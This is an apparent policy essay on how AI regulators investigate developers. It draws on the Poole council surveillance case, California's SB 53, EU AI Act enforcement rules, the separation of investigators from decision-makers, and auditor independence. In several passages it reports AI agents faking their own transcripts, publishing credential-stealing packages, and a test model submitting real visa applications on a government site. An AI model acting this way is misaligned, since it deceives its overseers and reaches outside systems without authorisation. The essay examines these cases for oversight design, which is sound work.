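In January 2008 Jenny Paton applied for a place for her daughter at an oversubscribed primary school in Poole, England. She and her partner owned one home inside the school's catchment area and another outside it. Two callers told the council that the family did not live at the first address, and one said Paton had boasted about the trick. On 8 February, the day of the second call, the head of children's services asked for permission to watch the family, and the head of legal services granted it. An education officer then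 spent three weeks driving past both homes. He sometimes watched from a parked car and once followed Paton's car along ten roads to a school. The Independent's *Council defends 'minimal' spying* reported that the council watched the family 21 times and had used the same powers in two other catchment cases.

The officer concluded that the family lived outside the catchment area. The council weighed his report with its other evidence, decided the family had been living inside the area on the date that counted, and gave the girl her place. Paton learned about the surveillance only because officials told her in March.

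In *Ms. Jenny Paton and others vs. Poole Borough Council* (2010), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance, ruled that the council had acted unlawfully. It concluded that the council had been enforcing its school admissions policy, not investigating the crime of fraud as it claimed. The tribunal saw no evidence that the council had ever prosecuted a parent over a false address, or threatened to, and the application form warned only that the child might lose the school place.

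Most of the other faults were visible in the officials' own paperwork. They had named no specific crime. They had described Paton's documents as fraudulent, although the surveillance was supposed to find out whether they were. They had listed all three children, aged between 3 and 10, as targets. And the council needed to know where the family had lived on 11 January, which watching them in February could not directly show. The tribunal accepted that the council had good reason to make further enquiries, and the approving official had taken advice on whether a false address could be a crime. But he worked for the council that was investigating the family, and he missed faults that an outsider might have caught.

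### Which conduct and which companies to cover

A broad mandate lets a regulator deal with harms that nobody foresaw, while under a narrow one companies know what to expect and judges have specific terms to enforce. For AI, the choice matters most in setting the duty to report incidents, because a regulator can hardly investigate incidents it has not heard about.

California chose a narrow duty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

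- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), changes them or copies them out, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. Such a risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
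- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A foreign government could therefore steal a model's weights without the developer having to report it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published with recommendations for California, adds that developers cannot judge with confidence whether a deception meets the last test. It proposes a list of observable events instead, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not harm results. This looks better than either a vague mandate or the present one because it covers many more events and a developer can tell fairly easily whether one has happened.

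The EU's definition of a reportable incident may be too narrow. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Legislators defined that term before they added rules for general-purpose models. It covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in at Hugging Face may fit none of these, since "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission has said in guidelines that it will also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but guidelines do not bind the courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but, according to the Institute for Law & AI, did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds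 of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

A definition that is too narrow can also lead to overreach. The regulator may stretch it to cover an obvious danger, and a court may later decide that the regulator exceeded its powers.

Broad statutory wording has already caused trouble for Anthropic. A 2018 law lets US agencies exclude suppliers that might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" government systems. A judge in California found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic, but a federal appeals court in Washington separately upheld the company's exclusion under the 2018 law. A critique of the appeals court's decision, published by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the majority's dictionary definition of "manipulate" would cover nearly any deliberate design choice. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

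Legislators also have to decide which companies to cover. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and public data do not show whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in exceeded that threshold. The institute would therefore make frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for extending reporting further, citing University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

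They are right that a size threshold misses this danger. But a duty on everyone who runs an AI agent would produce more reports than a small office could handle, and most of those people would never hear of the duty. SB 53 already lets members of the public report incidents and encourages developers to report on smaller models. A regulator could build on those voluntary reports before it asks for a wider duty.

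### How much suspicion an inquiry needs

Under American law, an agency needs very little suspicion to demand information. In 1950 the Supreme Court let the FTC require salt producers to report whether they were obeying an earlier order. The court added that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

A low threshold for opening an investigation suits AI because most breaches would happen on a company's own servers. A regulator that needed evidence first would depend on the company, its employees or the press to provide it. But an investigation takes up the company's time and damages its reputation even if the regulator finds nothing, and a government could use one to punish a critic. The 1980 restrictions on the FTC dealt with part of this problem by requiring the agency to state the suspected conduct in each consumer investigation.

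Article 91 of the EU AI Act takes a middle course. The Commission may ask a provider for its technical documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach, but it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information and set a deadline. An official could still state a false purpose, as the Poole case shows, but a court could compare the stated purpose with what the official did.

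Regulators can also use a neutral rule to choose which companies to question, as the AI Office did in August with its requests about missing summaries of training data. If the Office questions one company about one incident, it should have to record why it chose that company.

### What the regulator can demand

Documents are the easiest evidence to demand, and a company can usually produce them without stopping work. But they are only as reliable as the company's records. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents faked their own transcripts, so an investigator who read only the transcripts might have believed a false account.

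Interviews help investigators because an engineer can explain which logs to trust. The Commission can interview company staff. Companies must answer factual questions, but the EU's top court ruled in a 1989 competition case that the Commission cannot force a company to admit a breach.

Article 92 goes further by letting the AI Office test a general-purpose model itself if the provider's information is insufficient or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and request access through an API (a connection that lets software send inputs to a model and receive its answers) or by other technical means, including access to source code. Testing can show what a model does under pressure, which documents may not. It can also expose trade secrets, and a regulator that held a copy of the model's weights would become a target for thieves. For most purposes,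 the AI Office can avoid holding a copy by testing the model on the provider's own machines.

Neither article gives the AI Office a right to enter premises, which the Commission has in competition cases. Entry matters less for AI because much of the evidence is in data centres that the developer may not own. The right would still be useful if a regulator had good reason to think staff were deleting logs.

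California's Office of Emergency Services has much weaker powers. An incident report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. SB 53 does not let the office order a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The Institute for Law & AI proposes letting the office compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts, and require developers to keep evidence for five years. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists model access and mandatory incident reporting among the powers Britain lacks.

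### Who has to approve

After the Poole case, Parliament took away councils' power to approve their own covert surveillance. Since 1 November 2012, the Protection of Freedoms Act has required them to get a magistrate's approval before it starts. An order that took effect the same day also requires the suspected offence to carry a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, or to involve underage sales of products such as alcohol and tobacco.

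The threshold would not have protected the Paton family, because fraud carries up to ten years in prison. A magistrate might have protected them by asking the council what suspected crime justified surveillance of a three-year-old. The tribunal's ruling alone gave less protection because it was limited to the facts of the case. *Spying on school parents was unlawful and breach of human rights* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2010) warned that councils might still spy on families for similar reasons. Poole apologised and stopped using RIPA for school places, according to *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case* (Local Government Lawyer).

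Councils now use these powers much less. The campaign group Big Brother Watch counted about 8,500 council operations over roughly two years before the ruling, or more than 4,000 a year. In 2013–14, the first full financial year under the new rules, the Office of Surveillance Commissioners recorded about 4,400 authorisations by all public bodies outside law enforcement. The Department for Work and Pensions accounted for nearly three-quarters of them, leaving little more than 1,000 for councils and all the other bodies. The two counts used different methods, but the fall is too large to be explained by that difference. The new law was not the only cause, because the fall began before 2012, probably because councils disliked the publicity.

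The reform probably hindered some legitimate investigations, but the number is unknown because these figures leave out cases that councils never pursued. Councils can no longer use RIPA against littering or dog fouling, which carry only fines. They can still use it against large-scale rubbish dumping and serious trading fraud, and the exception for underage sales protected investigations that depend on secrecy. Overall, the reform seems to have ended surveillance for trivial offences and slowed it for serious ones.

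Approval in advance matters most when the target does not know about the investigation, because people cannot complain about surveillance they never discover. The Law Gazette reported that the Poole ruling was the first the tribunal had published about a council's use of these surveillance powers, although councils had been running thousands of operations a year.

The case for prior approval is weaker for open inspections, because the company can object. The US Supreme Court still required a warrant in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). In 1975 an inspector from the federal workplace safety agency asked to inspect a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, but its name had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector in without a warrant, and the court took his side by five votes to three.

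The court required very little, however. To get a search warrant in a criminal case, the police usually need evidence that a crime has probably occurred. The safety agency needed only to show that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as spreading inspections across industries by number of employees. A judge could issue the warrant without telling the company, so the agency could still arrive unannounced. The requirement does prevent one serious abuse, because an inspector who picks a firm out of spite cannot point to a neutral plan, but the dissenting justices thought that such a warrant added almost nothing.

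A US AI regulator would probably need such a warrant to enter a developer's offices. The Supreme Court allows warrantless inspections in a few industries with a long history of close regulation, such as liquor and firearms, but AI has no such history.

The AI Office does not need a judge's approval to demand information or test a model under Articles 91 and 92, although it must consult a board of member-state representatives before an evaluation. The lack of prior approval is reasonable for information requests, because the provider knows about the request and can challenge it in the EU's courts. Access to source code should require an outside check beforehand, because a later court ruling cannot make an investigator forget the code. If a regulator ever gained covert powers over developers, it would need an independent judge's approval to use them, for the reason the Poole case illustrates.

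### Keeping the material secret

Companies report more willingly if the regulator keeps their reports confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the public will see only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. The EU AI Act protects trade secrets and source code, and lets the Commission share information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements.

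Too much secrecy stops other developers from learning about a fault that their models may share. SB 53 does not let the state warn them. The Institute for Law & AI proposes confidential alerts to exposed developers and quick publication of anonymised findings. These measures would solve much of the problem without revealing a company's secrets. Secrecy also stops outsiders from seeing whether the regulator ignored a warning or pursued a company without good reason, so an independent inspector should be able to read the full files.

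Companies also want to know whether a regulator will use a report against them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Aviation regulators go further, giving people who report incidents protection from some sanctions. Similar protection for AI developers could encourage reports of near misses, but a blanket promise would let a reckless developer escape sanctions by confessing. Protecting only prompt and complete reports of unintended events would limit that risk.

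### An escape that caused no damage

An Anthropic test that led to 20 real visa applications shows how the rules differ. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the model being tested was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted the applications there. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the episode itself.

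| Rule | Must the developer report it? | Could an inquiry open? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | No. Nobody died or was hurt, and the known facts do not suggest deception | Yes, if the attorney general suspects another breach, such as ignoring the developer's own safety framework |
| SB 53 with the November 2026 proposals | Perhaps, within 48 hours, depending on the new definition | Yes, if the legislature adds a power to investigate incidents |
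| EU AI Act | Probably not, since there was no listed harm and apparently no security breach | Yes, by a request under Article 91 to check compliance, if the Act covers the model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet, as it takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not yet |
| White House task force | It says yes, at once, but no statute sets out the duty | Only under other laws |

The most practical route is for the AI Office to use Article 91 to ask whether Anthropic had assessed and reduced the risk of its models acting outside their tests. Providers have this duty whether or not they must report a particular incident. Anthropic could respond that the Act does not cover models still in testing, a question that remains unsettled. Although the EU's reporting duty is narrow, the AI Office has a broad power to ask questions, so it can investigate an escape once it hears about it.

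California's attorney general also has general powers that do not depend on SB 53. CalMatters reported that he sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. A case over the visa forms would be harder, since they did no obvious damage.

The November proposals would widen incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. They have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them, though Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly. If a reportable escape means that the model "circumvented its developer's controls", Anthropic could say that its model only opened a public website that nobody had blocked. A rule that covered any unauthorised action on an outside system would include the visa forms.

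New York's deadline will be 72 hours, as CSIS notes, while the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines that vary with the severity of the incident. A company can report within two days that something happened, but it often needs longer to explain it, and may send guesses if it must explain everything at once. A short notice within 48 hours, followed by a mandatory full report some weeks later, would avoid this. SB 53 currently makes the second report optional.

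### Whether approval is too slow for AI

Some experts think oversight must speed up because AI agents work fast. Imogen Stead of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, says that reporting times must fall dramatically and that governments as well as laboratories need real-time data, according to Antena 3's *Coșmarul AI-ului scăpat de sub control*. If an agent can break into another company over a weekend, a regulator that waits a week for a judge may act too late.

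But approval steps have caused few of the delays so far. Anthropic's model filed visa forms in May and August, but the company did not disclose this until October. The AI Office spent months without access to Mythos because it had no power to demand it. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decided how, when and what to report. A reporting duty would shorten such delays without involving a judge, since the legislature approves the duty once, when it passes the law. Companies can only report incidents they notice, so the law should also require them to monitor their agents.

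Getting a judge's approval does not have to be slow, either. An American judge can issue an inspection warrant without hearing the company. In Poole, the council had five weeks between the second phone call and the day it sent out school offers, so it could have waited a few days for a magistrate without delaying the offers.

Real emergencies need an exception. In Britain, a minister can issue an urgent interception warrant before a judicial commissioner reviews it, but the review must happen within three working days, and the commissioner can order the material destroyed if the warrant was unjustified. An AI regulator could get access to a developer's systems on similar terms when an agent is still active or evidence might disappear. Officials should have to publish how often they use the exception and how often the reviewing judge finds the use unjustified, because it would become the normal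 route if they could invoke it whenever they were in a hurry.

For most other incidents, an immediate order to preserve logs and model versions lets investigators wait a few days for permission to examine them. The order itself doesn't need a judge's approval, because it reveals nothing to the regulator and puts little burden on the company. Stopping a model that is still causing harm requires a shutdown order, which is a different power with different risks.

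## Separating those who investigate from those who decide

The manager who approved Poole council's surveillance of the Paton family worked for the council and missed faults in the request that an outsider might have caught. The problem is more serious when the same body also decides whether somebody broke the law and how much they must pay.

Four enforcement bodies that both investigated and decided cases ran into trouble between 2002 and 2024. British Customs lost its prosecutors, the Financial Services Authority reformed its decision committee, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission lost the power to have its own judges impose penalties for fraud. The European Commission lost three merger cases in court but kept all its powers. Its experience suggests that a regulator can keep deciding its own cases if courts review its decisions strictly and it fixes the faults they find. The US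 Constitution, though, may not allow this arrangement for some penalties.

### Why investigators tend to confirm their own case

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers had to increase. Many students guessed a narrower rule, such as "rising by two", and then proposed sets like 8, 10, 12, which fitted both rules. Only six found the real rule without first announcing a wrong one. The others had mostly tested sets that fitted their guess. Testing a set that didn't fit it, such as 1, 2, 50, would have shown them the guess was wrong.

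An investigator can do the same with a company. If officials believe that Calder, the heater maker, hid a defect, they will ask for emails about overheating and may never ask for the tests that the heaters passed. Wouter Wils, a European Commission official, discussed this in a 2004 article on competition cases, *The Combination of the Investigative and Prosecutorial Function and the Adjudicative Function in EC Antitrust Enforcement*. He added that officials also want to justify the effort they have already spent and to show that their agency is active. Even honest officials can be biased in all these ways. If Calder turns out to be innocent after two years of work, for example, the head of the agency has to explain why it spent the money.

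Combining investigation and decision also has advantages. People who have investigated a product for years know more about it than a judge does, and a single body can apply the rules consistently. The US Supreme Court held in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) that a state medical board could investigate a doctor and then decide his case, because the combination did not by itself prove bias. An agency's high success rate doesn't prove bias either, since a careful agency drops its weak cases before they reach a decision.

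### Four ways to divide the work

Legislators can separate the functions to different degrees. Applied to Calder, the main designs look like this:

| Design | Who decides Calder's case | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate staff | The head of the regulator, advised by officials who did not work on the case | The head may have launched the investigation and want it to succeed |
| Separate decision panel | A committee within the regulator, made up mostly of outsiders | The investigators may brief the committee in private |
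| Separate prosecutor | A court, if an independent prosecutor thinks the evidence is good enough | The investigators may keep evidence from the prosecutor |
| Court | A judge or jury, after the regulator brings the case itself | The case may take years, and the judge may know little about heaters |

Most US federal agencies have had to use at least the first design since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Act bars staff who investigate or prosecute a case from advising on the decision, but it exempts agency heads, who can approve a charge and later rule on it.

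### British Customs loses its prosecutors

London City Bond, a warehouse company in east London, stored alcohol on which nobody had yet paid duty. In the 1990s fraudsters declared lorryloads of it for export, which exempted it from British duty, and then sold it in Britain. Customs and Excise, the department that collected the duty, let many loads through so that it could catch the organisers. The frauds cost the government hundreds of millions of pounds.

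Customs also employed the lawyers who prosecuted its cases. The head of the warehouse had been passing information to Customs officers, who did not properly reveal this to the courts or the defence. Defendants who knew this could have argued that Customs had assisted the fraud through its informant. In July 2002 the Court of Appeal quashed several convictions in *R v Early*, finding that Customs had withheld material and that its witnesses had misled trial judges. Another large trial collapsed in Liverpool that November.

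The government had already tried a weaker form of separation. After an earlier review by Gower and Hammond, it made Customs' prosecutors answer to the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, but they remained employees of Customs. Mr Justice Butterfield, the judge who reviewed the London City Bond affair, concluded in July 2003 that this was not enough and recommended that a separate authority take over prosecutions while Customs kept the investigations. The Revenue and Customs Prosecutions Office opened in April 2005 and merged in 2010 into the Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales.

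This targeted restriction was sensible, because a lawyer whose own department ran the informant has a reason not to ask awkward questions about him. But it addressed only part of the problem, because the officers had done much of the concealing. A separate prosecutor has less reason to protect the investigators but still sees only the files they hand over. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by running a model through 500 tests and giving the people who decide the case only the 12 results in which it misbehaved, when they need all 500.

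### The Financial Services Authority repairs its committee

When the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's main financial regulator, decided to fine a firm, the law required at least one person who had not gathered the evidence to take part in the decision. The FSA therefore set up a separate panel, the Regulatory Decisions Committee, most of whose members came from outside its staff.

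In 2003 the committee fined the insurer Legal and General £1.1 million for mis-selling endowment mortgages, which borrowers repay from an investment that may fall short. The company appealed to an independent tribunal. In January 2005 the tribunal agreed that the company's sales controls had been defective, but rejected much of the FSA's case that mis-selling was widespread. The FSA had relied on a sample of sales that the tribunal did not think could support that conclusion. The tribunal later reduced the fine to £575,000.

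The tribunal also criticised how the committee had reached its decision. The committee was formally separate from the FSA's enforcement staff, but those staff could talk to it when the company was not there to answer, and it depended on the FSA's staff for legal advice.

The FSA reviewed its process and published changes in July 2005. The changes gave the committee its own lawyers, required enforcement staff to share with the company what they told the committee, and required lawyers from outside the case team to check each case before it went forward. Parliament did not have to change the law, and the Financial Conduct Authority kept the committee when it took over from the FSA in 2013.

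The same reform let settled cases bypass the committee. Two senior FSA managers approved settlements instead, and a firm that settled early could get up to 30% off its fine. Most firms settle, so the committee never hears most cases. This saves time, but a firm with a decent defence may settle to avoid losing the discount.

### The SEC's in-house judges

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, can sue in federal court or bring a case before judges it employs. Until 2010, those judges could impose penalties only on regulated people and firms, such as brokers. Congress then allowed them to penalise anyone, under the Dodd-Frank Act passed after the financial crisis. In-house cases had no jury, and defendants had fewer ways to obtain evidence than in federal court. A losing defendant's first appeal went to the SEC's commissioners, who had authorised the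 case.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2015 that, from October 2010 to March 2015, the SEC won against 90% of defendants in contested cases before its own judges, but against only 69% in federal court. The commissioners also sided with their agency against 53 of 56 defendants who appealed to them. A former SEC judge told the newspaper that her superior had criticised her for ruling too often for defendants. The SEC's inspector general investigated and found no evidence to support the allegation.

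The gap in win rates does not by itself show that the SEC's judges were biased, because the two groups of cases were different. If the SEC sent its simple cases to its own judges and its difficult ones to court, it could win 90% of the first group and 69% of the second even if every judge were equally strict. *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?* (2017), by the law professor Urska Velikonja, found no robust link between where the SEC brought a case and how it ended, and showed that the win rates depend heavily on which cases one counts. Her study is better evidence than the newspaper's percentages, although no such study can fully account for how the SEC chose where to send each case.

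The separation did fail in another way. In 2022 the SEC admitted that enforcement staff had been able to open memos that lawyers wrote to advise the commissioners on pending cases. In 2023 it dropped 42 pending cases. The SEC said the access had not affected its decisions in the cases it reviewed first, but defendants could not check that. An AI regulator that promises to separate its investigators from its decision-makers should also give them separate databases.

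The courts restricted the SEC for a different reason. In 2020 the SEC ordered George Jarkesy, who ran two hedge funds, to pay a $300,000 penalty after accusing him of misleading investors. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that he had a right to a jury. The majority reasoned that a financial penalty for fraud resembles a traditional fraud lawsuit, which the Constitution reserves for juries. The majority did not say that the SEC's in-house judges were biased.

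The SEC can still seek the same penalties, but only in federal court. The same reasoning applies to other agencies. If a US AI regulator fined a developer for lying about its safety tests, the case would closely resemble fraud, and the developer could probably demand a jury. A fine for reporting an incident late has no obvious equivalent in common law, so it is harder to predict whether a court would require a jury. Congress could avoid the question by requiring the regulator to seek every penalty in federal court, much as SB 53 requires California's attorney general to seek penalties in court.

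### Why the European Commission kept its merger powers

The European Commission both investigates large mergers and decides whether to forbid them, so it combines the two powers about as fully as any body in this section. In 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance annulled three of its bans within five months.

In June the court annulled the Commission's ban on the British holiday company Airtours buying its rival First Choice. It found a series of errors, including a misreading of a one-page extract from a market study. In October it annulled the ban on Schneider Electric's takeover of Legrand, another French maker of electrical equipment. Part of the Commission's final case had not appeared clearly in its written charges, so Schneider had no proper chance to answer it. Three days later the court annulled the ban on the packaging company Tetra Laval buying Sidel, because the Commission had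 not shown convincingly that the harm it predicted would occur.

Mario Monti, the competition commissioner, proposed reforms before the end of the year. The Commission appointed a chief competition economist, who could give an opinion independently of the case team. It also set up panels of experienced officials from outside the case team to look for weaknesses in each major case. Companies got earlier access to the evidence. In 2004 the governments of the member states gave the Commission a broader legal test for blocking mergers, so the Commission ended the episode with slightly more power.

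Several things probably explain why the Commission did so much better than Customs. The court found bad analysis and an unfair procedure, but nobody had shown that officials deceived a judge. The court also explained precisely what was wrong, and in two of the cases it did so only about a year after the ban. The Commission then changed its practice before anyone forced it to.

Politics also helped. National governments could amend the merger law only if the Commission proposed the change and all fifteen of them agreed, so angry companies could not easily get it cut back. Companies also had a reason to keep the Commission in charge, because without it a large merger might need approval from several national authorities, each with its own deadlines. The FTC's opponents in 1980 had no comparable reason to protect the agency.

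These all occurred together, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. The difficulty of changing EU law can explain why governments did not cut the Commission's powers, but not why they all agreed to extend them. Their agreement suggests that the Commission's reforms had won at least some trust.

Schneider won in court, but it had already bought Legrand's shares and ended up selling the company. The courts later rejected nearly all of its claim for damages. The Commission blocked five mergers in 2001, none in 2002 or 2003, and one in 2004. It may have become more cautious after its defeats, or it may have had fewer bad mergers to stop because the merger boom had ended.

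The economists gave the Commission the expertise it had lacked in 2002, but it again decided a case using evidence the company had not seen. In 2013 the Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying its rival TNT, relying partly on a statistical model of prices that it had changed after last showing it to UPS. The court annulled the ban in 2017, by which time FedEx owned TNT.

### The AI Office as investigator and judge

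The EU has chosen a similar design for AI. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, investigates providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission decides whether to fine them. Since July 2026 the office has also supervised certain AI systems, such as those built into very large online platforms. The amending law lets the office itself investigate these systems, issue preliminary findings and adopt the final decision.

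Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers their basic protection. It extends to them the rights that a 2019 EU regulation gives companies selling ordinary products (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). The authority must state its reasons, tell the company how to challenge the decision, and normally give it at least ten working days to comment beforehand, unless the order is urgent.

A fine requires more steps, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and can ask for more time. If the Commission finds no grounds for a decision, it must formally close the case, but it can reopen the case if, for example, the provider misled the Commission.

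The provider can see the evidence only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file in full, but they can't show it to the company. They have one week to ask for a version they can share, which the Commission grants only in exceptional cases. This protects rivals' secrets but may work badly for AI, because the people who best understand a strange test result are often the engineers who built the model, and they aren't allowed to see it.

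The Commission can also make a provider switch off logging that would record the tests, so that the company cannot track what the Commission is testing. And the company has no right to see the internal documents of the Commission or of the scientific panel that advises it. With both provisions in force, if the AI Office tested a model 500 times and treated most of the results as internal, the company might have no way to find out about the tests that its model passed. The Commission should say explicitly that raw test results, along with the settings and the scoring method, belong in the file that the company's experts can read. The UPS case suggests that a court would expect something like this anyway.

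The regulation also omits a protection that the Commission uses in competition cases, where a hearing officer from outside the case team settles disputes over evidence and runs an oral hearing if the company wants one. In AI cases the company has a right only to reply in writing, and the Commission itself settles disputes about the file. Adding a hearing officer would cost little, as would adding a review panel like those of 2003. The scientific panel could supply reviewers, with some care. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the scientific panel has 60 independent experts. The AI Act lets this panel warn the AI Office about dangerous models, and the Commission can appoint its members to test them. An expert who has done either should not then review the case.

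The time limits favour the Commission. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, but each formal request for information or other investigative step restarts the five years, up to ten years in total. If a provider stopped breaking a rule in January 2027, the Commission could send a request in December 2031 and still fine it as late as December 2036. Another request before then could move the deadline to January 2037, when the ten years run out, and court proceedings could extend it further. A long limit is useful when a company has hidden something, but it also lets an agency leave a case open for years because nobody wants to admit that the case is weak.

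A separate draft covers the AI systems that the office now supervises. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this draft names six steps that would restart the five-year period, again with a ten-year cap, and lets companies see the file only through outside advisers. The Commission invited comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, broadly supports both sets of rules in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It asks for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment of the parties over time limits. Protecting third parties matters for accuracy as well as fairness, because a researcher or business customer who fears exposure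 may withhold evidence that helps either side.

The AI Office has mixed financial incentives. Fines on these systems go into the general EU budget, so the office does not directly profit from them. But it can recover all its enforcement costs from a company that broke the rules, and it has no such right if it clears the company. The amounts may be too small to influence anyone. Still, it would be simpler to charge every supervised company a regular fee, whatever the result of an investigation.

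Finally, a provider can go to court. The EU's Court of Justice has what the European Commission's *Article 101* page calls "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines on model providers, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them based on its own view of the right amount. Its review of whether the provider broke the law is more limited, and checks the Commission's finding for errors of law, fact and reasoning. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a broadly similar arrangement in *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), where an Italian competition authority had fined a drug company and courts could examine the decision thoroughly.

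The weakness is that an appeal against a large EU fine often takes several years, and a frontier model may be obsolete by then. The court has a fast-track procedure, which it used for Schneider and Tetra Laval. An early dispute over whether the AI Act covers models in testing would be a good candidate for it, because the ruling would affect every later case and the AI Office could correct its approach before building many cases on a mistake.

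### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Some AI laws and proposals rely on private bodies to test models, because governments have few people who can do it. These bodies do not impose fines, but their reports may determine whether the regulator opens a case. Their independence from the developer therefore matters as much as the separation between investigators and decision-makers within the regulator.

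Rif Saurous, who works for the non-profit evaluator METR, told California senators in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" because they want the labs to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Even an evaluator who charges nothing faces this pressure, because they need access to the next model and a developer that disliked their last report can invite someone else.

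California has passed laws to create a register of AI auditors and set standards for them. The registry bill, AB 1405, shows how far ordinary conflict-of-interest rules can go. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the version before the committee in July 2025 required auditors to enrol with a state agency, publish their procedures and keep their records for ten years. An auditor could not take a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, or audit a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. It also could not have a financial interest in the company "other than financial compensation for performing an audit".

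That exception leaves the main conflict of interest in place. An auditor with one large customer may depend on that customer more than an employee would, since employees have some protection against being sacked. The bill did not have the state choose the auditor, and it applied only when another law required an audit. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the bill, arguing that AI auditing lacks agreed standards, rules of professional conduct and resources. That is a fair description of the field, but it is a better reason to write standards than to leave auditors unsupervised.

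Under the 2025 version of SB 813, a developer whose model had a certificate from a private organisation approved by the attorney general would get a legal presumption in its favour if somebody later sued over harm. If developers could choose among the approved organisations, they would have a strong reason to pick the most lenient, and each organisation would know it. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a lax organisation, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

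The expert panel that reported to Governor Newsom in November 2026 went further. It recommended licensing auditors, revoking the licences of those without enough independence or expertise, and considering whether state officials should assign auditors to developers. Assignment would remove most of the pressure that Saurous described, because an auditor could not lose its next job by writing a harsh report.

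Good experimental evidence for this comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to commission yearly pollution audits. Normally each plant chose and paid its auditor, and the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

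The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assignment achieved by itself. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, and they are harder to do for AI than for smoke, because two evaluators may disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability. Regulators would need to agree on some standard tests before they could check an auditor's work this way.

When a high-risk AI system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside assessment, the European Commission already assigns it to an approved testing body, which the provider pays directly but does not choose. For its own evaluations of general-purpose models, the Commission appoints the experts. It must consider any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months, and whether it has hired them before. The second check is sensible because an expert who relies on the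 Commission for income may learn to find what it expects. Assigning experts at random from an approved list would help reduce their dependence on both providers and the Commission.

The White House accord does much less, since the six companies hire their own auditors. In the FRONTIER Act in Congress, and in any other bill that relies on auditors, the clauses to check are those on who selects the auditor, sets the fee, and can end the contract. If the developer controls all three, even many other independence rules will not make much difference.

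### The cost in time and experts

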